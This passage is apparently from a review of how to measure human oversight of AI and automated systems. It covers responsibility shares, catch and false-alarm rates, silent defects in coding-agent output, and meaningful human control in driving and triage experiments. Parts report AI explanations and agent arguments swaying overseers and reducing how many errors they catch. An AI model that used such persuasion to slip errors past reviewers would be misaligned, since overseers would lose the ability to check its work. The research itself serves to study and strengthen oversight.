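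The first experiment had 60 participants. Half saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, which gave them a d′ of 1, and half saw easier ones, for a d′ of 2.3. Everyone did 100 trials with a system whose d′ was 1 and 100 with one whose d′ was 2.3. In the second experiment, 30 other students saw the hard rectangles and used two accurate systems, one of which had a very different threshold and flagged about 80% of all items. Afterwards, participants rated their own contribution with each system from 1 to 7.

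| Experiment | Person's d′ | System's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3, same threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3, different threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model predicted the order of the six conditions almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured shares. The second experiment also confirmed the less obvious prediction that people would rely much less on an accurate system whose threshold didn't suit them.

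Despite the high correlation, the prediction was far off in one case. When weak inspectors used an accurate system, their share was more than three times the prediction in both experiments. This is also the situation that matters most for oversight of highly capable systems. The gap reflects a fairly small difference in behaviour. A rational inspector would follow the system about 98% of the time, and a share of 46% corresponds to following it about 90% of the time. The extra influence made performance worse. Person and system together reached a d′ of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so these participants would have done better to ignore the rectangles and always follow the system. Douer and Meyer attribute this to people overestimating their own ability.

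Felt contribution also followed the measured share closely, with a correlation of 0.94. It depended more on how good people thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. Douer and Meyer call this rating subjective responsibility, but its three questions are about reliance, such as whether the participant had used the system's indications. Only one item in the questionnaire mentioned responsibility, and it was about other people. Participants rated whether "a human remains responsible" when aided by this system. In the first experiment, the weak inspectors rated the accurate system 4.3 on that item and their own contribution 2.5. The wording differs too much for a direct comparison, but people may well think that someone who contributes little is still responsible.

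### The operator who obeyed the alarm

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an example from an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor shows that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic rinse. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and shows a full container as empty, and the rinse then ruins the milk.

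An alert is correct 99.975% of the time, while operators estimate that they have a 90% chance of knowing whether a container is empty. When an operator doubts an alert and believes the container is full, there is still a 99.8% chance that it is empty. An unnecessary rinse costs 5,040 shekels and an unnecessary inspection costs 750, mostly in lost production. On average, he loses about 11 shekels by obeying the alert and about 748 by inspecting the container. He should always obey, so H(Z|Y) and his share are both zero.

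Douer and colleagues asked five employees about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed with the supervisor. The researchers compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to blame a person's character for behavior that the situation explains.

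Five people are too few to show a general tendency, and the supervisor had a point when he said the operator could have called him, because in the scenario the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier. The share of zero depends on leaving that option out, since the calculation allows only two choices, rinsing or a 15-minute trip to the container. By the calculation's own figures, an operator who suspected a false alert should have made any call that would settle the matter and cost less than about 11 shekels.

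Outsiders sometimes consider the machine's role. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, an experiment with 300 retained responses, participants attributed less responsibility to a fictional legal reviewer when AI did more than supply information. But the descriptions also varied the reviewer's authority, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's role.

### Judging a single event

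Nobody can compute entropy from one missed bleed. For a single past event there is an older measure, which comes from a structural model of causation by Chockler and Halpern. A person's action is pivotal if a different action would have changed the outcome. Her responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes, mainly to what others did, that would make her action pivotal. Suppose three radiologists vote on a scan, the majority wins, and all three miss the bleed. No single vote would have changed the result. If one colleague had voted the other way, though, each of the remaining two votes would have been decisive, so N is 1 and each radiologist's responsibility is 1/2. Had the vote been two to one, each of the two who missed the bleed would score 1.

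The pivotality score, 1/(N + 1), can differ greatly from the human share. In the cheese factory, the milk would have survived if the operator had not pressed the button, so N is 0 and his pivotality score is 1, while his human share under ResQu is 0. The pivotality score reflects what would have happened if he had acted differently, but not whether he had any reason to do so. Douer and Meyer object that it is deterministic and applies to a known set of actions, whereas designers need an average over many uncertain future events. The human share is therefore better for comparing two tools before buying one, or for reviewing a long and stable record. Investigators of a single accident can use 1/(N + 1) if they know who did what and how the actions combined, especially if several people were involved.

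Investigators will usually also want to know whether the person's decision made sense at the time. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for this. The first compares what a rational person would believe from her own information, from the system's output, and from both together. Her share of responsibility is larger when the combined belief is closer to the belief based on her own information alone. The second scores her action by its expected value relative to the best available action.

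In their example, adapted to the hospital, a tool flags a scan that looks clearly healthy to the radiologist. The chance of a bleed is 72% based on the flag alone, 1% based on her own reading, and 8% based on both. Her share of the information is 79%. She rejects the flag and the patient turns out to be bleeding, but her decision still gets the top score of 1 for reasonableness, because rejecting was by far the better choice given the information she had.

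The reasonableness score has a technical flaw in that it depends on the units of the payoffs, because it is an exponential function of the difference in expected value. With the example's payoffs, which range from −20 to 10, accepting the flag scores almost 0. Dividing every payoff by ten leaves the choice unchanged but raises that score to 0.20. An inquiry would have to fix the scale in advance or use the score only to identify the best action.

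For moving machines, a counterfactual measure can be based on the options a person had left. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much one agent's movement reduces another's collision-free movements, compared with what would remain if the first agent had moved as expected. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves her 40% of the safe movements she would otherwise have had, the robot scores 0.6. The score depends on which movement is treated as expected, such as keeping a constant speed or giving way. Unlike the human share, it can show a loss of control even if the pedestrian does exactly what she would have done anyway.

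## Does the person catch the machine's errors?

A radiologist can have a large share of the outcome because she corrects the tool's mistakes or because she replaces its correct results with wrong ones. To tell which, the hospital has to compare what she did with the correct result for each scan. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 research seminar whose participants listed detecting and overriding wrong outputs among the possible measures of effective oversight.

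### The four cases

An output is right or wrong, and the overseer accepts or overrides it.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Missed error |
| **She overrides it** | False alarm | Catch |

The right-hand column gives the catch rate and the left-hand column the false-alarm rate. Research on reliance describes the same cases as over-reliance, when people accept wrong outputs, and under-reliance, when they override right ones.

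Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how the four cases determine accuracy when a decision has only two options. Each case is expressed as a share of all outputs:

system's accuracy = correct acceptances + false alarms

final accuracy = correct acceptances + catches

False alarms belong in the first line because the system was right about them before the person stepped in. Subtracting one line from the other gives the person's contribution:

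final accuracy − system's accuracy = catches − false alarms

A person improves on the system only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. When there are more than two options, she also has to choose the right replacement. A doctor, for example, can reject one wrong diagnosis and substitute another.

### Same override rate, opposite results

Suppose the brain-scan tool labels 1,000 scans as bleeding or clear, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Radiologists D and E each check all 1,000 scans and override 50 labels.

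| | Radiologist D | Radiologist E |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overridden | 45 | 5 |
| Right labels overridden | 5 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 45% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.6% | 5% |
| d′ | 2.4 | 0 |
| Wrong labels after review | 60 | 140 |

D misses 55 errors and adds 5, which leaves 60. E misses 95 and adds 45, which leaves 140, so the hospital would have had fewer errors with no review. D's d′ is z(0.45) − z(0.0056) = −0.13 + 2.54 = 2.41. E's two rates are equal, so her d′ is 0, like radiologist C's.

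A good d′ does not guarantee a useful review either. Radiologist B had the same d′ as A, but her review of 500 flags raised the number of mistakes from 100 to 233. When one output in ten is wrong, there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, so the review reduces the number of mistakes only if the catch rate is more than nine times the false-alarm rate. When one in a hundred is wrong, the catch rate has to be more than 99 times the false-alarm rate. A hospital may accept extra false alarms if missed bleeds are much worse, but it should then say how much worse.

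### What experiments find on average

Few experiments report all four cases, but many compare a person using AI with the AI alone, which gives the difference between catches and false alarms. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

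People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study that used the same set-up and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People alone could spot fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and reached 69% with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected. At classifying pictures of birds, people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI, a net gain of 17 correct answers per 100 over the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI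 worse* adds that people want to contribute something and underestimate how accurate the systems are.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step of the automated process, so the exact figures could change, but the same pattern in two nearly separate sets of studies is reassuring.

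Only 171 of the 1,955 results, fewer than 9%, include a measurement of the AI alone. The rest show whether AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she stops the few errors that would kill someone, and neither meta-analysis can rule that out.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

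Finding out where checking fails requires watching people check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the remaining two. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting the code, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

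Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each review got:

| Stage reached | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages.

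Nearly everyone checked something, but people most often missed defects because they checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to add up a club member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. An employer who counted any extra check as a review would have recorded a review for 92% of these defects.

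Participants' own reports were a poor guide to whether they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Eye movements and heart measurements gave no reliable sign of a miss. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing it.

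The 39% applies only to these defects. Participants fixed only 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. They fixed 28% in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks, which gave participants a stronger reason for suspicion than people usually have at work.

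Suspicion may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people produced those 11 results, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. They measure effective oversight by whether participants fixed the planted defect, so the measure does not penalise damaging correct code and cannot be used to calculate d′.

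When an agent works for longer, the timing of a catch also matters. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model examine 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical error entered after 18% of the run, long before its effects were visible. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A human overseer reading the log might have done better. But someone who noticed only at the end could not always have undone the damage, because restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. A catch rate for agents should therefore count only errors caught by a deadline, such as before the agent sends a payment.

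### Screening proposals with AI advice

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 real proposals for a global health challenge. The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Screeners worked without AI, with only the recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions.

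Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. A rationale made no significant difference when the AI's objection was factual. When the criterion was a matter of judgement, screeners followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were affected as much as volunteers. People who never see the recommendations will still agree with many of them, so these numbers need to be compared with the condition without AI.

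More agreement did not mean better decisions. In the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, AI recommendations improved on human-only screening, but adding rationales did not improve quality further. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that a 2026 revision found recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and to make fewer "productive overrides", the revision's term for catches.

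Screeners who clicked more when reviewing the AI's factual objections overrode them more often. This doesn't establish that looking harder improves oversight, because screeners who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find support for their view.

Other experiments on explanations gave similar but less clear results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people rely on the AI somewhat more without substantially changing their accuracy, however persuasive the text. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a study by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that it was right. The differences among the four kinds of support tested narrowly missed statistical significance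 (p = 0.055). Cohen's team has since dropped "persuasion" from the paper's title and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

By contrast, explanations were associated with a larger advantage over people working alone in the 2026 meta-analysis. Both findings can be true. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a person accepts 80% of its right answers and catches 40% of its errors. In a two-option task, she is right 76% of the time. If an explanation makes her accept 90% of the right answers but catch only 20% of the errors, her accuracy rises to 83% even though she catches half as many errors. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would miss that decline.

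A person's threshold can also shift while their accuracy stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that participants who received recommendations performed as well as those who did not, but needed less evidence to decide that the target was present. Their thresholds also shifted as they gained experience with the recommendations. A company that changes its interface should therefore measure catches and false alarms again, even if accuracy has not changed.

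### Reading override rates from everyday use

Most organisations do not know which outputs were wrong, but they can easily count overrides. That count becomes useful once an audit of a random sample has estimated the error rate. An overseer cannot catch more errors than she overrides outputs, so

catch rate ≤ override rate / error rate

If 10% of a welfare office's automated decisions are wrong and its staff override 1%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, and fewer if any of those overrides are mistaken. By the same reasoning, radiologists D and E could have caught at most half of the errors in the outputs they reviewed. If staff override more outputs than are wrong, some of the overrides must be mistaken. If they override 24% of outputs and only 20% are wrong, they override correct outputs in at least 4% of all cases.

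Claude Code users who approve 97% of permission requests turn down at most 3%. They could have stopped every request they should have refused if those made up only 1% of the total, but at most half if they made up 6%.

Comparing override rates between workplaces requires even more care. An office whose system refers only doubtful cases to staff will have a higher override rate than one where staff see every case, even if the staff are equally good. The rate also depends on what the software records as an override. If a caseworker changes the system's answer by editing the applicant's details, the software may record that she accepted its output.

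### No agreed right answer

Telling the four cases apart requires a standard for calling an output wrong, and people can disagree about that standard. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants made lending decisions using an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation when an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. These overrides are false alarms if the lender's only aim is profit, but many of them are catches if its aim includes equal treatment. The lender has to choose its aim before anyone can score the overseers, and a score reported without that aim will look more objective than it is.

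A panel of experts can supply the standard for what counts as an error, as in the MIT Solve experiment. A "missed error" is then a disagreement with the panel. That is reasonable when panels of similar experts would mostly agree, which an organisation can check by convening two panels and comparing their judgements.

Even when several answers are defensible, researchers can measure how far a person follows the machine. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For each of four analytical choices and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

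The specialists chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Assuming that nobody picked an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip that determined which option the agent favoured also determined the specialists' choice in about 72% of these decisions. If the specialists chose both options equally often, the ResQu formula would give them a human share of about 0.58 for the same behaviour. Unlike the coin flip, the formula cannot show how often they would have agreed with the agent anyway.

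More than half of the specialists thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This doesn't show that they made a mistake, since they may have accepted a good argument, as an open-minded expert should. But if the agent had leaned the same way for everyone, as an ordinary product might, 50 analysts would have produced largely the same analysis, and their agreement would have looked like independent confirmation. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code, which many people already use for such work.

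### Errors too rare to count

Estimating a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 errors. A reviewer will see that many in about 960 outputs if one in ten is wrong, but if one in a thousand is wrong, she will need about 96,000 outputs, or 640 nights of work at 150 a night. By then the tool will probably have changed several times. A hospital can get an answer sooner by pooling the records of all its radiologists, but the average may hide one who catches nothing.

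Rare errors also make the reviewer's job harder. If one output in ten is wrong and she catches half of the errors, she reduces the number of mistakes as long as her false-alarm rate is below 5.6%, which requires a d′ of about 1.6. If one in a thousand is wrong and she still catches half, her false-alarm rate has to be below 0.05%, which requires a d′ of about 3.3. With a lower d′, she could still do some good by overriding only the most blatant errors, but she would miss most errors.

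The person checking the machine may also stop trying as hard. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee a system gets harder and more expensive as the system becomes more reliable. A catch rate measured when errors were common therefore probably overstates how many errors people will catch in a better version of the same tool. Planting errors makes up for the shortage of real ones, but the planted errors have to be rare and realistic enough that people don't become more alert than usual.

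### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Suppose its AI recommends lending to 600 applicants, and the loan officer refuses 60 of them. Of the other 540, 27 default. Those 27 are errors she missed, but the bank cannot tell how many of the 60 refusals were catches and how many were false alarms. Her catch rate could be anywhere from 0%, if all 60 would have repaid, to 69% (60 of 87 bad recommendations), if all 60 would have defaulted.

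The gap is different when the AI recommends refusal. If the officer lends anyway, the bank will eventually see from the repayments whether she was right. But if she accepts the refusal, nobody finds out whether it was a mistake, so the bank can count how many errors she caught but not how many the AI made. Proposals that a screener rejects have the same problem, because an unfunded project may never get the chance to succeed.

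More records of the same kind will not show the bank whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could ask independent experts to judge the refused applications, though they can only estimate who would have repaid. It could also lend to a random sample of the people its officer refused and see whether they repay. If 10 of the 60 got loans and 8 repaid, most of her refusals were probably false alarms, although such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. The bank would lose money on any loans that weren't repaid. A hospital could not ethically run a similar test by withholding treatment from patients whose scans show a bleed, but it can order second readings for a random sample of the patients cleared by both its tool and its radiologists.

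## Does the system answer to human reasons, and do people feel in control?

A lender has to settle its aims before anyone can count its loan officers' errors, and one influential theory of meaningful human control makes such aims part of what control means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed the theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), in response to a debate about autonomous weapons in which many scholars and policymakers agreed that people should keep meaningful control but had no detailed theory of what that meant. They argue that a person can be in the loop without having meaningful control, and that even someone who has a real effect on the outcome lacks it if she misjudges what the system can do.

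### Tracking and tracing

The theory adapts an account of when people are responsible for their own actions, by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that account, the process behind an action has to respond to strong reasons for acting otherwise, and it has to be the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help someone in the street fails the first test, because he recognises the reason to help but can't act on it. Someone who acts because of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these tests into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines:

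- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different, so a good record does not prove that a system tracks human reasons. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and labelled new pictures correctly. It did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

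The relevant reasons can belong to someone other than the operator. A self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry, and when it does, it tracks the legislators' reasons rather than the passenger's. The reasons can also be bad ones. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is culpable. People can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and therefore about whether a system tracks them, so measuring tracking requires first deciding whose reasons are relevant.

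### A motorcyclist on a country road

Suppose a partly automated car is overtaking on a country road, and a motorcyclist is in the lane it is about to re-enter. The relevant reason to wait is that moving over could kill the rider.

Tracing can hold without tracking. A driver may know that her car sometimes fails to detect motorcyclists, and that she is responsible for what it does. If the car then fails to detect a motorcyclist and swerves too fast for her to correct it, tracking fails despite her understanding, because the rider's safety made no difference to the car's path.

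Tracking can also hold without tracing. Another car detects motorcyclists reliably by day and always leaves room for them, but can't detect them at night. Its engineers know this and consider safe use the driver's responsibility. The driver accepts that responsibility but believes the car can detect anything. During the day, the car protects motorcyclists as everyone would want. But nobody both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for it, so nobody is prepared to keep it off the road after dark. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between a weapon's programmers and the commanders who use it.

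Whether a system is judged to track human reasons depends partly on what counts as part of the system. If the driver of the first car had pulled the wheel back in time, the car and driver together would have responded to the rider's safety, even though the car alone had not. The theory counts human operators as part of the system, but an assessor who tests only the car could conclude that the system fails to track human reasons.

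### Turning the conditions into scores

The direct way to test tracking is to change the reasons and see whether the system's behaviour changes with them. *CARE Drive* (2026) does this for automated driving with vision-language models, which process images and text. It assesses whether a model's decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons, though the tester still has to choose those reasons.

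*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes an "evaluation cascade" that Calvert and colleagues devised for tracing. An assessor scores each person or other agent involved from 0 to 5 on four aspects: exerting operational control, human involvement, ability to understand and use the system, and understanding of their own moral responsibility for it. The highest score any agent receives on an aspect becomes the score for that aspect, and the lowest of the four aspect scores is the final score. A car that could drive itself or be driven manually scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final score was 2.

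Taking the lowest score makes sense, because a strong sense of responsibility cannot make up for ignorance of what the car can do. But taking the highest score separately for each aspect can hide exactly the gap that the theory warns about. The engineers and driver of the car that fails at night might score as follows:

| | Understands the system | Understands own responsibility | Lower of the two |
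|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If the other two aspects also score 5, the cascade gives this car full marks for tracing, although nobody meets both parts of the condition. An assessor could avoid this by taking each person's lower score and then the highest of those, which gives 1. The scores would still be one assessor's judgements, and a single disputed rating could change the result.

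### Calvert's principles and framework

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, offers a more general method that has no scores at all. It starts from nine principles. Two of them are tracking and tracing. The others are to:

- distinguish people close to the system's operation ("proximal"), such as its user, from those further away ("distal"), such as regulators
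- consider the whole system and how its parts interact
- apply meaningful human control both when designing a system and when evaluating it
- keep improving control, through the user's growing experience as well as through training and software updates
- involve a broad range of stakeholders
- make clear how the person and the machine share control
- build in backups in case something fails.

The framework arranges the people and organisations around the technology by how directly they influence it. The user and sometimes a remote supervisor are at the centre, then come designers and trainers, and then government and society. The assessor fills in this map for a particular system in five steps. For the brain-scan tool, they might go like this:

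1. Identify the parts of the system, such as the tool, the radiologist, the hospital, the vendor and the regulator, and sort them into near and far.
2. Examine what those nearby can do. The radiologist can reject flags, and experience may teach her which ones to doubt.
3. Examine what those further away can do. The vendor can make the tool flag more scans, and the hospital can pay for training.
4. For tracing, follow the chain of control from each person to the tool, and check their knowledge, their ability to act and the available backups.
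5. For tracking, establish whose reasons the tool should respond to and how they enter its design and evaluation.

The map could be useful. For missed bleeds, which the radiologist never sees, it would point to the vendor and the hospital. But it comes with no rule for deciding whether there is enough control, so two assessors could agree on everyone who is able to step in and still reach different verdicts. Calvert says work on quantifying meaningful human control is continuing and seems to be specific to each field. The paper checks the framework against the principles Calvert built it from and sketches its use in medical diagnosis, but does not assess an actual tool.

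### Three kinds of control in a triage experiment

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure people's control over an AI system while they used it. They had 21 people with no medical background play a doctor in a pandemic. Participants sent each of 16 simulated patients to intensive care, to a hospital ward or home, with only three intensive-care beds and six ward beds available. Everyone did this first alone and then with an AI agent in three different roles, in random order, with a new set of patients each time.

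The researchers measured three kinds of control. To measure subjective control, they asked participants how much control they had felt and had them rate how content they were with four of the decisions. Normative control was the share of decisions that followed the ethical guidelines for triage, as judged in advance by an ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience. To measure moral control, the researchers compared each decision with the participant's earlier answers about whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a bed. A decision scored +1 if it fitted those answers, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it did neither.

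| Who decided | Subjective control | Guideline compliance | Average moral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, alone | No significant difference between designs | Lowest | −0.02 |
| The participant, with advice from the agent | | Higher than alone | 0.12 |
| Participant and agent, who divided the patients | | Highest | −0.22 |
| The agent, on prior instructions | | Not significantly different from alone | −0.14 |

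Only guideline compliance clearly separated the designs, and it is a doubtful measure of control. Compliance was lowest when participants made every decision alone, which is when they had the most control. They may have complied less because this was always their first round, or because the agent knew the guidelines better than they did. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure because a team can follow the guidelines by coincidence.

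The overall compliance rate of 54% is also hard to interpret. The nurse judged each patient without considering how many beds were left, so a shortage could make compliance impossible. A participant might also have sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone worse off. That would count as a violation even though it was a deliberate use of control.

The moral scores were not significantly different from zero. The researchers blame this on eliciting participants' values with abstract questions instead of realistic choices. The last row of the table suggests that the scoring was also at fault. In that row, the agent decided every case with a formula that included the participant's stated values, so those values had some influence by design, but the score did not reflect it.

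Participants did not report feeling significantly less in control when the agent decided everything than when they decided every case themselves, even though they could not change any of the agent's decisions once the round had begun. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The paper nevertheless concludes that its subjective measures are sensitive enough to detect differences between designs. But the ratings that differed were not about control. They were about how believable and likeable the task was and how heavy its moral burden felt. The experiment leader also reported that many participants found the task difficult and that some worried about whether they had done the right thing.

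### Two ways to share a steering wheel

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared what drivers felt with what they did. Twenty-four students and researchers from Delft University of Technology drove in a virtual-reality simulator. The car kept a fixed speed and followed a pre-recorded path past slower traffic, and the driver could only steer. On every automated drive, the path at some point led towards a motorcyclist, without any warning. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation might cause collisions and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

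Each driver did four drives with shared control and four with traded control. In shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time, so she can feel where the automation is steering and push against it. In traded control, the automation stops steering once she applies more than a small set force to the wheel, and gradually takes over again after she relaxes.

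With shared control, drivers reacted to the failure sooner, intervened more often, needed less peak force and stayed further from a collision. The researchers used somewhat different rules in the two modes to time reactions and count interventions, so those two differences may partly reflect the rules. The modes did not differ significantly in how much the driver and automation steered against each other, how smoothly the car moved or how far it strayed from its programmed path. Drivers also tended to rate shared control higher on whether they had sufficient control, understood the car and worked together with it, though the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

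Drivers gave the ratings in a questionnaire after each drive. It drew on *Meaningful human control* (2021), which translated tracking and tracing into four properties that developers can work towards. George and colleagues covered three: compatible representations, in the human and the system, of each other and the situation; the ability and authority to control the outcome; and a link to a person who is aware of being responsible. They predicted 15 relationships between the ratings and what the simulator recorded.

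| Driver's rating | Measures expected to predict it | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Reaction time, maximum force, steering reversals, jerkiness, time to collision | Higher ratings with slower reactions, the opposite of the prediction; nothing for the rest |
| The car understood my intentions | Conflict over the wheel, number of interventions | Higher ratings with less conflict, as predicted; nothing for interventions |
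| I understood the car | Conflict, steering reversals | Nothing |
| We were working together | Conflict, maximum force, steering reversals, interventions | Nothing |
| I felt responsible | Interventions, distance from the programmed path | Nothing |

Only one prediction came true. With 15 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce an average of 0.75 significant results. A strict correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.0033. The link between conflict and feeling understood remains significant (p = 0.001), but the link between slow reactions and felt control does not (p = 0.014). Relying on the second result would be unwise until a larger study replicates it.

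If the link between feeling in control and reacting late is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Drivers who feel in control may become complacent and react late, or late reactions may require larger corrections, which feel more like control than small ones do. George and colleagues doubt the first explanation because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings. However, their statistical model adjusts for the type of control, so drivers could still become complacent within each type.

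The confirmed relationship is a problem for anyone who wants to use such ratings to measure tracking. The car followed the same path with the same settings whoever was driving, yet drivers felt that it understood their intentions when the wheel resisted them less. As George and colleagues point out, a manufacturer could create this feeling by tuning the steering, without making the car any more responsive to what the driver wants.

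Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high under both types of control. This may show only that they had understood their instructions. Telling a driver that she is responsible helps to meet one part of the tracing condition, but it does not make her any more able to avoid the motorcyclist.

### What felt control is evidence of

There is still a good case for asking people, because tracing depends partly on what a person understands. A steering log cannot show whether a driver knew that her car might miss a motorcyclist, or whether she thought of herself as responsible. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* used interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta to evaluate both tracking and tracing. An interviewer can compare what a driver believes about her car with what it can do, which is better evidence of her understanding than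 her own rating of it.

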